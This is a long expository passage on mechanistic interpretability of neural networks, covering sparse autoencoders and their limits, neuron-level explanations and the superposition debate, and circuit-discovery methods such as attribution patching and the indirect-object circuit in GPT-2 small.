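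Sparsity makes the problem solvable, because a vector of 512 numbers cannot determine 4,096 unknown activations unless nearly all of them are zero. Finding the sparsest solution exactly is still computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues also worried that a very powerful method might recover features that the network could not access, so they chose an autoencoder about as powerful as an MLP layer.

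Bricken and colleagues applied the method to the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In a dictionary of 4,096 features, they found several that responded to one specific thing, had a matching effect on the output and corresponded to no single neuron. They also argued that the typical learned feature was interpretable, and that the features together explained a non-trivial part of what the layer did. Also in 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues independently applied the method to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

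Learned features were easier to describe than neurons, but Bricken and colleagues said they had found no satisfactory way to measure whether an autoencoder had worked. Low reconstruction error and sensible descriptions do not show that the network uses the learned features.

### Features that depend on the dictionary

If the autoencoder were recovering the network's own features, its results should not depend much on the number of features in its dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, using eight autoencoders with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They asked whether the set of learned features was complete, with nothing missing, and whether each feature was atomic, not made up of others.

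To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. They compared the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. When they compared a dictionary of 1,536 features with one of 768, 657 features in the larger dictionary fell below this threshold, including one for the phrase "make sure".

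Lengthening the dictionary is not a full remedy, because longer dictionaries also tend to merge features. Suppose that a network represents "blue" and "square" by perpendicular directions, and that both are present with strength 1. A dictionary with an entry for each has a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with one entry for "blue square", halfway between them, gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, a long enough dictionary can therefore lower its loss by learning nine combinations instead of six basic features.

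To look for such merging, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 learned features. It had 2,304 entries and used about four to rebuild each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The components also resembled the features of smaller dictionaries.

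The breakdown is partial, since the components account for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The overlap also has another possible explanation. In the toy models, features that often occurred together ended up side by side when there was no room to make them perpendicular. A network with an indivisible Einstein feature might place it near "science" and "German" for the same reason, and the second autoencoder would still split it. Leask and colleagues have firmer grounds for their practical conclusion that no dictionary size is right for every purpose and researchers should choose one to suit the task. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn nested dictionaries of several sizes at once, are a possible fix because they seem to merge features less.

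The learned features also depend on chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations. Each had 16,384 features, and they differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were close to the average. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

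Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting stable features from the reconstruction damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than deleting unstable ones, even when they deleted four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower activity. The unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatic descriptions of them mentioned substrings (fragments of words) 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

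Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared, together they occupied much the same part of activation space in every run. The autoencoders may have learned different sets of axes for the same space. For instance, if a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, several sets of straight directions would describe the circle about equally well. Hu and colleagues take the result as an example of an explanation that is stable at a higher level while its parts vary.

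That reading favours describing regions of the state space over listing features, but the support is modest. The unstable features' directions had an effective dimension of 59 to 65% of the space, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. We learn little about what the network does in so large a region from knowing that these features lie there, and the stable features pass a test of uniqueness that a sceptic might have expected them to fail. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the runs and kept the features that recurred most, which gave more stable dictionaries that reconstructed the activations nearly as well.

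### Interpretable features in random networks

A method for finding what a network has learned should give different results on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models, on the same models before training, and on copies with weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread. As a control, they replaced each token's vector in trained models with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

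They then had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder and tested the descriptions. A judge saw passages with some tokens marked and used the description to decide whether the feature fired on those tokens. The score was the probability that the judge rated a correct marking above an incorrect one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control was near chance. But in the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones.

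In the random networks, the autoencoders seem to have found features for individual tokens. A random network still turns each token into a consistent pattern, which the autoencoder can learn as a feature. "Fires on the word *table*" is then a correct description, although the network's training had nothing to do with it. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. At every depth of the random networks, most features responded to one or a few tokens. In trained networks, the later layers had features that responded to a wider range of tokens, as more abstract features would.

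So the experiment is stronger evidence against the score than against the autoencoder. Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may capture information from trained networks that is absent from random ones. But a high average score had been one of the main arguments for learned features, and it can no longer serve as one without a comparison to a random network. The BERT study provided a similar reason for caution, because random directions had coherent top examples.

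### A test of usefulness

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to avoid the question of which learned features are real by testing whether the features are useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used them to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight chat model. Their training set had 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks (text added to trick the model into complying). They used another 3,850 prompts, from other sources and with different jailbreaks, to test whether a detector still worked on unfamiliar material.

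The competing method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the numbers in the residual stream with weights fitted to labelled examples. On unfamiliar prompts, the probe ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 99.9% of the time. The best single feature could not fit even the training set. Detectors with about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The researchers had expected the probe to fit the training set better, but they thought a detector based on a few meaningful features would hold up better on new prompts.

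This is partly because the autoencoder loses information. When the researchers fitted a probe to the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its score fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The features did help the researchers notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, a difference any detector could have used to separate the prompts without recognizing harm. The researchers removed this difference, which may have made the probe look better.

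The team decided to make autoencoder research a lower priority, citing similarly disappointing results elsewhere. One of the papers it cited, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that simple alternatives could match autoencoders even at spotting faults in datasets. The two groups shared some members, so their results are not entirely independent.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that such tests do not measure what they are meant to. He argued that even a perfect decomposition of the activations might not yield a better detector than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiments tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that a negative result shows a limit of interpretability in general rather than of autoencoders. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied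 that the decision rested on many results, and that if a method were worth so much investment, it should not be so hard to find a use for it.

Marks is right about the detectors built from a few features. But his objection does not explain why the probe also performed worse on the reconstruction, where it could use everything the autoencoder had kept. That is the more serious finding for faithfulness, because the autoencoder can reproduce activations closely on average and still discard information that matters on unfamiliar inputs, which an auditor would care about most.

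Marks and his opponents disagreed less about what the features are useful for. Marks was content to treat autoencoders as a tool for clustering activations that also gives some link to the network's mechanisms, and one of the DeepMind researchers similarly described them as a way to generate hypotheses. This is much less ambitious than listing all of a network's concepts, but it is enough for much of the later work that builds circuits from learned features.

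### Interference weights

Even a perfect list of features would not make a network's connections easy to interpret. Components of a transformer affect one another through the residual stream. The strength of a connection between two components, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the direction the earlier one writes to and the direction the later one reads from. When there are more features than dimensions, these directions must overlap, so unrelated features end up connected.

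The three features in the plane already show this. The network should connect each feature to its own readout and to no other. Instead, the nine connections are

| | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Feature 2 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Feature 3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

The six connections of −1/2 serve no purpose. They are harmless when one feature is present but cause errors when two are. Someone reading the table without knowing its origin might conclude that the features inhibit one another, as neurons A and B did in the two-neuron network. Useless or harmful connections are called interference weights.

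In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic identified such weights in a trained one-layer transformer. The model has 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream 256 numbers wide. The direct path from the current token to the next-token scores alone has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million, virtual weights. The embedding and unembedding tables that determine these weights contain only about 2.1 million numbers, so they cannot all be set independently.

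To describe the MLP layer as well, the researchers replaced it with 4,096 learned features from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from its input. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, features and output scores gave about 331 million virtual weights. The researchers then measured the weights' effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is an estimate of how far removing a weight moves the model's output probabilities, and helpfulness is how much removing it raises the loss.

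In one example, the model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" instead favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Other paths through the model outweigh it, and its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the strongest weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size removes "utions" from the top and moves "E" to second place. This case does not depend on the quality of the learned features, because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens.

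Some large weights are meaningful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights favoured the pieces from which the model builds Chinese characters. Across the whole model, almost all the weights with the largest effects were helpful, but those with medium effects were a mix of helpful and harmful.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01, so the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% lowered that probability by about 7%, but left about 50 million of the 331 million connections, many times the number of parameters in the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many of these helped very little. Turner, Wu and Batson estimate that keeping only the most helpful 2.4%, or about 8 million connections, would preserve 90% of the total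 benefit. Their estimate ignores any combined effect of removing so many weights at once.

Pruning therefore does not reduce this model to a short list of connections that a person could read. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the choice of units is the problem, and that grouping tokens by language or part of speech, for example, might simplify the wiring. A change of units did simplify the connections in the two-neuron network, where the new units were the sum and the difference of the activations. No one has yet found such units for the one-layer model, and without them even a perfectly interpretable set of features would leave millions of connections to explain.

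## Explaining a neuron by what it adds to the output

Explaining a neuron requires knowing both what makes it fire and how it affects the rest of the network. An MLP neuron affects the network by multiplying one fixed vector by its activation and adding the result to the residual stream. In 2026 several research groups studied neurons through this effect and concluded that they are much easier to understand than the low scores of earlier descriptions had suggested. Some of these researchers also argue that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons.

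### Reading the output vector

Most recent language models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights, g and u, and one set of output weights, w. If x is the residual stream's vector at some position, rescaled to a standard size, then

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

addition to the residual stream = activation × w

SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU that stays close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so the first factor acts as a gate. The neuron adds almost nothing when the gate is closed. When it is open, the second factor sets the strength and sign, so the neuron can push the stream along w or −w. Some researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles and study them separately.

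A neuron's trigger depends on g and u, and its effect depends on w. These are separate weights, so a neuron with a confusing trigger can have a simple effect. One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project of Anthropic's fellows programme. The neuron makes the token "John" more likely in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and also in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, so the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its triggers. An automatically written description of when it activates doesn't mention John.

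Neuron 2760 is close enough to the end of the model that we can estimate its effect on the prediction directly from its output vector w. Let t be the vector that the unembedding step uses to score "John". If we ignore the remaining layers and the final rescaling, the neuron changes the score by activation × (w · t). Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds a negative multiple of w. For example, if the activation is −3 and w · t is −0.5, the score rises by 1.5, which makes "John" about 4.5 times as likely relative to any token whose score stays the same.

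This shortcut is less reliable for neurons in earlier layers, because many later components respond to what they add. Shone and Dunlap therefore read output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in a later vector would change if each number in an earlier one changed slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions and uses the average to translate a vector at a given layer into the words it tends to promote.

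The J-lens is an average, so it gives a neuron the same reading in every context, even when the neuron's effect differs between contexts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also report that very noisy values from some positions corrupt the average. The method is designed to find concepts that the model is ready to put into words, which according to Gurnee and colleagues are a small privileged set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. A neuron that helps with the automatic processing, for instance by marking where a clause ends, might seem to do nothing or get a misleading label.

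Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. This finding answered an old objection to explaining neurons by what they add to the output. Earlier work had suggested that a model represents the same concept differently from layer to layer, which would mean interpreting outputs separately for each layer.

Even a complete understanding of w would not explain what activates the neuron. Neuron 2760 may recognise two unrelated situations in which "John" is the right word, or it may amplify evidence for "John" that earlier layers have put into the stream. The description "adds *John*" does not distinguish between these two mechanisms.

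### How many jobs a neuron has

A neuron's output vector is fixed, so if that vector combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both whenever it fired with that sign, even when only one belonged. Shone and Dunlap looked for this and found it in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire reached a similar conclusion in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay based on months of looking at neurons. Cammarata had co-written *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's project to describe neurons automatically, and so helped build the case that the essay rejects. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In the OpenAI project, about 1.7% of neurons were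 interpretable by the most generous measure.

Counting poles makes the result look a little better than counting neurons would. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and even those could have a different job for each sign. Counting poles separately is reasonable because the two signs push the stream in opposite directions, but most people wouldn't say that a neuron with two different jobs has one meaning.

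The larger difficulty is that "job" can mean several things. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists five criteria that researchers use for a unit with a single meaning: it fires on a coherent set of inputs, reliably detects one concept, has a short description, plays one causal role, or cannot be split into smaller components. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. The "John" neuron arguably plays one causal role, and its effect has a one-word description, but the inputs it fires on have almost nothing in common.

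Cammarata admits that the 90% depends on such choices, especially on how many of a neuron's weak activations are counted. One neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. It has one job or several, depending on which of those weak activations are included. In some apparently unrelated cases, the next word was "boat", a connection the auditing tool missed because it used only the preceding text. For strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

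In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's follow-up paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) try to count a neuron's jobs with less reliance on a reader's sense of which texts belong together. They trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron each time it fires and which later neurons use its output, then group the occasions by these connections into "modes". Occasions with similar connections count as the same job, even if the texts look different. Most neurons had a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed the rest, although one neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Any grouping method still needs a rule for when two patterns of connections are different enough to separate, but everyone can apply the same rule.

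### Another explanation for mixed neurons

If most neurons do have one main job, Cammarata's explanation for the many that seemed not to is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then develops offshoots of it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the fully trained neuron would call it polysemantic.

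Under superposition, a network could combine almost any features that rarely interfere with one another, so there may be no reason why two particular things share a neuron, whereas under recursive generalization there is always a reason that a researcher can look for. But a chain of associations can link almost any two things after the fact. The link from "iy" to "do it yourself" is convincing only because "diy" comes between them, and the best evidence for such a link comes from watching the neuron acquire its parts in that order. Cammarata reports that this is now easier to do and that the pattern has held up everywhere so far.

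The most direct evidence against superposition comes from image networks, where the idea first took hold. The most famous polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. Cammarata now considers the standard examples misreadings. A network that stores a car feature among dog neurons must also recover it, as the ReLU readout did for the three features in the plane, but Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons. As far as Cammarata knows, no one has published a second circuit with the right structure.

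Both examples came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. When researchers first studied it, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. As with BERT, the significance of this figure depends on how interpretable random directions in the same layer would be. Stronger evidence comes from versions Cammarata trained across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, so that one neuron for cars replaced many neurons for particular kinds of car. Superposition would instead lead one to expect neurons in smaller networks to combine more unrelated things.

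Neurons may be messier in older networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that explanations based on AlexNet's neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. AlexNet dates from 2012, so this finding is compatible with Cammarata's claim that later changes in architecture made neurons cleaner. But it also means that neurons are not the natural units of every network.

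Language models would still have some superposition even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because packing features everywhere would create too much interference and partly because the stream needs much more compression. Llama 3.1 8B illustrates the second reason. Its 32 layers each have 14,336 MLP neurons, or 458,752 in all, and every neuron writes to a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. That is 112 output vectors for each dimension, so they cannot all be perpendicular. Even with single-meaning neurons, the model would therefore have the kind of interference weights that Turner, Wu and Batson found between learned features.

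### Weak activations

Almost all of these claims concern a neuron's strong activations. Tigges and colleagues tested how much the rest matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, the neurons of each MLP layer are divided into groups called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range over many texts.

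Different neurons fall below the cut on each token, so the result does not mean that 92% of the neurons are useless. It does bear on the dispute between single-unit and population explanations, because zeroing every weak activation destroys any code that depends on many small differences between neurons. If the model relied heavily on such codes to predict text, the loss should have risen much more than it did. Still, for a loss of 2, a rise of 2.9% would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6% on average, and an average can hide much greater damage on a few difficult tokens.

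*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checks the sparsity result on 23 open models. In the model Goodfire tested, each token also passes through an always-on shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If that expert's neurons are counted, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

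The group then fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many on each token. The number needed also rose with model size in the other three families of dense models, which have no experts.

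| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Reading the descriptions of 286,000 neurons for one token would take nearly 800 hours at ten seconds each. Sparsity as a percentage therefore does little to help a person follow the computation, although it may help an automated system.

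The same group raises a second doubt about mixture-of-experts models. Neurons in experts look unusually selective, but the router has already sorted the tokens before the neurons fire. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead of the router. Some of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting. The group has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

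### Can the descriptions predict firing?

A short label for a neuron is useful only if it lets someone predict what the neuron will do. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on a neuron before writing its label, whereas OpenAI's explainer had seen only five excerpts. The researchers then tested the agents' labels in several ways.

In the first test, a judge model read the description and decided whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, but that is an easy comparison. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong on 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge will pick 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires and 4,995 where it doesn't, so fewer than 2% of its picks will be right. Random text also contains few near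 misses, such as "Thursday" for the days-of-the-week neuron in GPT-2 XL.

The second test resembles OpenAI's ablation score. The researchers removed a neuron, put back activations simulated from its description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. For high activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. If only 80% of the damage were repairable, for example, that would be 58% of the total. This test is harder than detection because the simulation has to be right token by token and the network's loss determines which mistakes count.

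In a third test, models used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions apply beyond familiar examples. But the test only confirms triggers that the description already contains, so it cannot find unexpected ones.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire's results were based on and suggested trying others: patterns that the model must learn within the prompt, gibberish, "glitch" tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks. The suggestion is worth taking seriously because the BERT neurons seemed to mean one thing in questions and another in novels, so a neuron that is predictable on ordinary text may also have a trigger that ordinary text never contains.

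### From neurons to behaviour

Readable neurons are of limited use unless groups of them explain something the model does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a grammatical task. Llama 3.1 8B reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents", and must score "are" higher than "is". The researchers measured the difference between the two verbs' scores and looked for the smallest set of neurons that would preserve it.

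They ranked neurons by comparing each sentence with a version whose subject had the opposite number:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the changed version) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the difference in verb scores changes with the neuron's activation. A neuron scores high if its activation responds to the change in grammatical number and the verb scores depend on that activation. Arora and colleagues computed the gradient with a method called RelP, which holds gates, attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they had on that sentence. RelP is much less noisy than the usual approach and needs one backward pass through the network instead of ten.

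They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 new ones, with every MLP neuron outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. If m is the difference in verb scores, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m in the full model − m with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that all of them are at their averages. If the three differences are 4.6, 1 and 5, faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. The researchers also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the rest, which should bring the same ratio close to zero. A circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 came close to a perfect result on both tests. Circuits of learned features from sparse autoencoders were no smaller.

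Arora and colleagues found that earlier comparisons favoured learned features so strongly because many had used the wrong numbers to represent neurons. They had used the output of the MLP layer, which is the sum of each activation multiplied by its vector w. The coordinates of that sum are coordinates of the residual stream, and no nonlinearity acts on them one at a time. Part of the case for replacing neurons therefore rested on comparisons that did not involve neurons. Circuits made from the activations themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the MLP outputs.

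The second case study concerns questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic researchers had earlier used learned features to argue that a model answers this kind of question in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution, chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then scaled the activations of one group at a time. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, as the two-step account predicts. Scaling each of the other groups except "state" also changed the top answer.

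The six groups match those in the Anthropic study, which is encouraging because the model and units are different. But the researchers knew the earlier groups when they chose 23 neurons out of 257, and someone looking for Texas neurons in a question about Texas is likely to find some. The interventions are better evidence than the labels. Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions in the dataset. Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron with such an effect in GPT-2 XL.

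That neuron controls the kind of answer but not the fact, which appears to depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. In their view, a fact can be distributed and still readable. This weakens the argument that neurons cannot explain a fact because no single neuron stores it. It doesn't explain how the related concepts combine to give one particular answer, and two facts about the same person will share many related concepts.

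The gap between 200 neurons for a verb and 286,000 for a token in Gemma 3 arises because the models differ and the experiments explain different things. Arora and colleagues studied why the model gives a higher probability to "are" than to "is", with everything that the two sentences share held constant. A test based on the loss must account for the probability that the model gives the right next token out of its entire vocabulary, in any text. The grammatical circuit also relies on attention heads that the experiment left running to carry information from the subject to the verb.

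Even the small question has a complicated answer once the answer includes the connections between neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a little over 80% faithfulness. They say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need principled ways to cluster them. But a cluster is a new unit, defined by activity across its members, and researchers will have to show that it exists in the network independently of how they grouped the neurons.

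## How circuits are found, and what they have explained

Unlike a list of the neurons that matter to a behaviour, a circuit includes the connections through which they affect one another, so it can explain the behaviour as a series of steps. Researchers can test the explanation by changing one step inside the network and checking whether the later steps and the output change as the circuit implies.

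To define a circuit, researchers first represent the network as a computational graph. Its nodes are the quantities the network computes between input and output, and an edge joins two nodes if the network uses one directly to compute the other. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define a circuit as a subgraph, a selection of these nodes and edges, that carries out a coherent computation. The nodes can be any size. In GPT-2 small, a researcher could treat each of the 36,864 MLP neurons as a node, or each attention head and MLP layer, which gives only 156 nodes.

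### Circuits in an image network

*Zoom In* based its three claims (that features are meaningful, that circuits connect them, and that both recur across networks) mainly on neurons in InceptionV1. Some of these neurons detect curves, each at its own orientation. A curve neuron gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Each of these connects to it through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position in the image. When the earlier detector has a similar orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron fires when small pieces of curve appear in the right places. Detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it. To test this explanation, Olah and colleagues set the weights of new curve detectors by hand, and these behaved much like the originals.

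A larger circuit spans four layers and recognises dog heads. One pathway detects heads facing left, another detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Later neurons respond to heads facing either way. The network could have used a cruder method, such as detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, so researchers could not have inferred the two pathways just from its ability to recognise dogs.

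Olah and colleagues had less support for the claim that circuits recur. They had found curve detectors and one other kind of low-level feature in several image networks, but called this evidence anecdotal. Two networks can also have the same feature but compute it differently.

Circuits are harder to read directly from the weights of a transformer, because the positions an attention head copies from depend on the input. So researchers usually choose one behaviour and look for its circuit by intervening on the model.

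### How the search works

The usual search has five steps.

1. Choose a behaviour that one number can measure, and collect prompts that produce it. The number is often the logit difference, the score of the right next token minus the score of a particular wrong one.
2. For each prompt, write a contrasting prompt that has the same form but lacks the information needed for the right answer.
3. Run the network on both prompts. Then run it again on the original, but replace what one component sends to another with the value from the contrasting run. This is activation patching, applied to an edge.
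4. Score the edge by how much the measured number changes.
5. Prune the edges with low scores, and check whether the remaining circuit still produces the behaviour.

The choice of contrasting prompts determines what the circuit will explain, since anything the two prompts have in common drops out. If L is the measured number, e is the edge's value on the original prompt and e′ is its value on the contrasting one, then

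patching score = |L(with e′ in place of e) − L(original)|

Patching every edge is slow. With heads and MLP layers as nodes, GPT-2 small has about 11,600 edges, so scoring them all on 100 pairs of prompts would take over a million runs. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced most of this work with gradients:

attribution score = |(e′ − e) × ∂L/∂e|

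This score, in which ∂L/∂e is the gradient, is the same kind that Arora and colleagues later used to rank neurons. When the edge's value is a vector, the product is a dot product. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the edges, so each pair of prompts needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. The researchers then keep the edges with the highest scores.

The estimate is exact only if L changes in a straight line. Suppose L = 2e − e², with e = 0 on the original prompt and 1 on the contrasting one. The slope at the start is 2, so the attribution score is 2, but patching changes L by only 1. Syed and colleagues found errors like this in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The attribution scores accounted for 27% of the variance in the patching scores and were, on average, about twice as large as the patching scores.

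Even so, on two of three tasks the method was better than ACDC, an automated search that uses real patching, at recovering circuits that researchers had already found by hand. This is possible partly because the test depends only on how the edges are ranked, so a method can badly misjudge the size of an effect and still score well. The test also treats the circuits found by hand as correct, although Syed and colleagues admit that these are imperfect. They recommend using gradients to discard most edges and real patching to check the rest.

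Another remedy, known as integrated gradients, is to average the gradient over several points between e and e′. In the example, the gradient falls steadily from 2 to 0, so its average is 1, which gives the correct score. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a version of this method.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that earlier search methods assumed a circuit is the same at every token position. This is a poor assumption when the task depends on which of several names appears twice.

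### Indirect object identification

The standard example of a circuit in a language model comes from one such task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small usually predicts "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made many such sentences from 15 templates. On average, the model scored the right name 3.56 higher than the subject, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". For comparison, they used sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but left no name as the obvious answer.

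The search for the circuit worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly changed the logit difference, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on. It used path patching, which changes what a head sends directly to a chosen later component without changing what it sends through other heads. It found 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
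|---|---|---|
| Previous token | Word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to this position |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| Induction | Second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and signal a repeat |
| S-inhibition | Last word | Attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Last word | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
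| Negative name mover | Last word | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Last word | Raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

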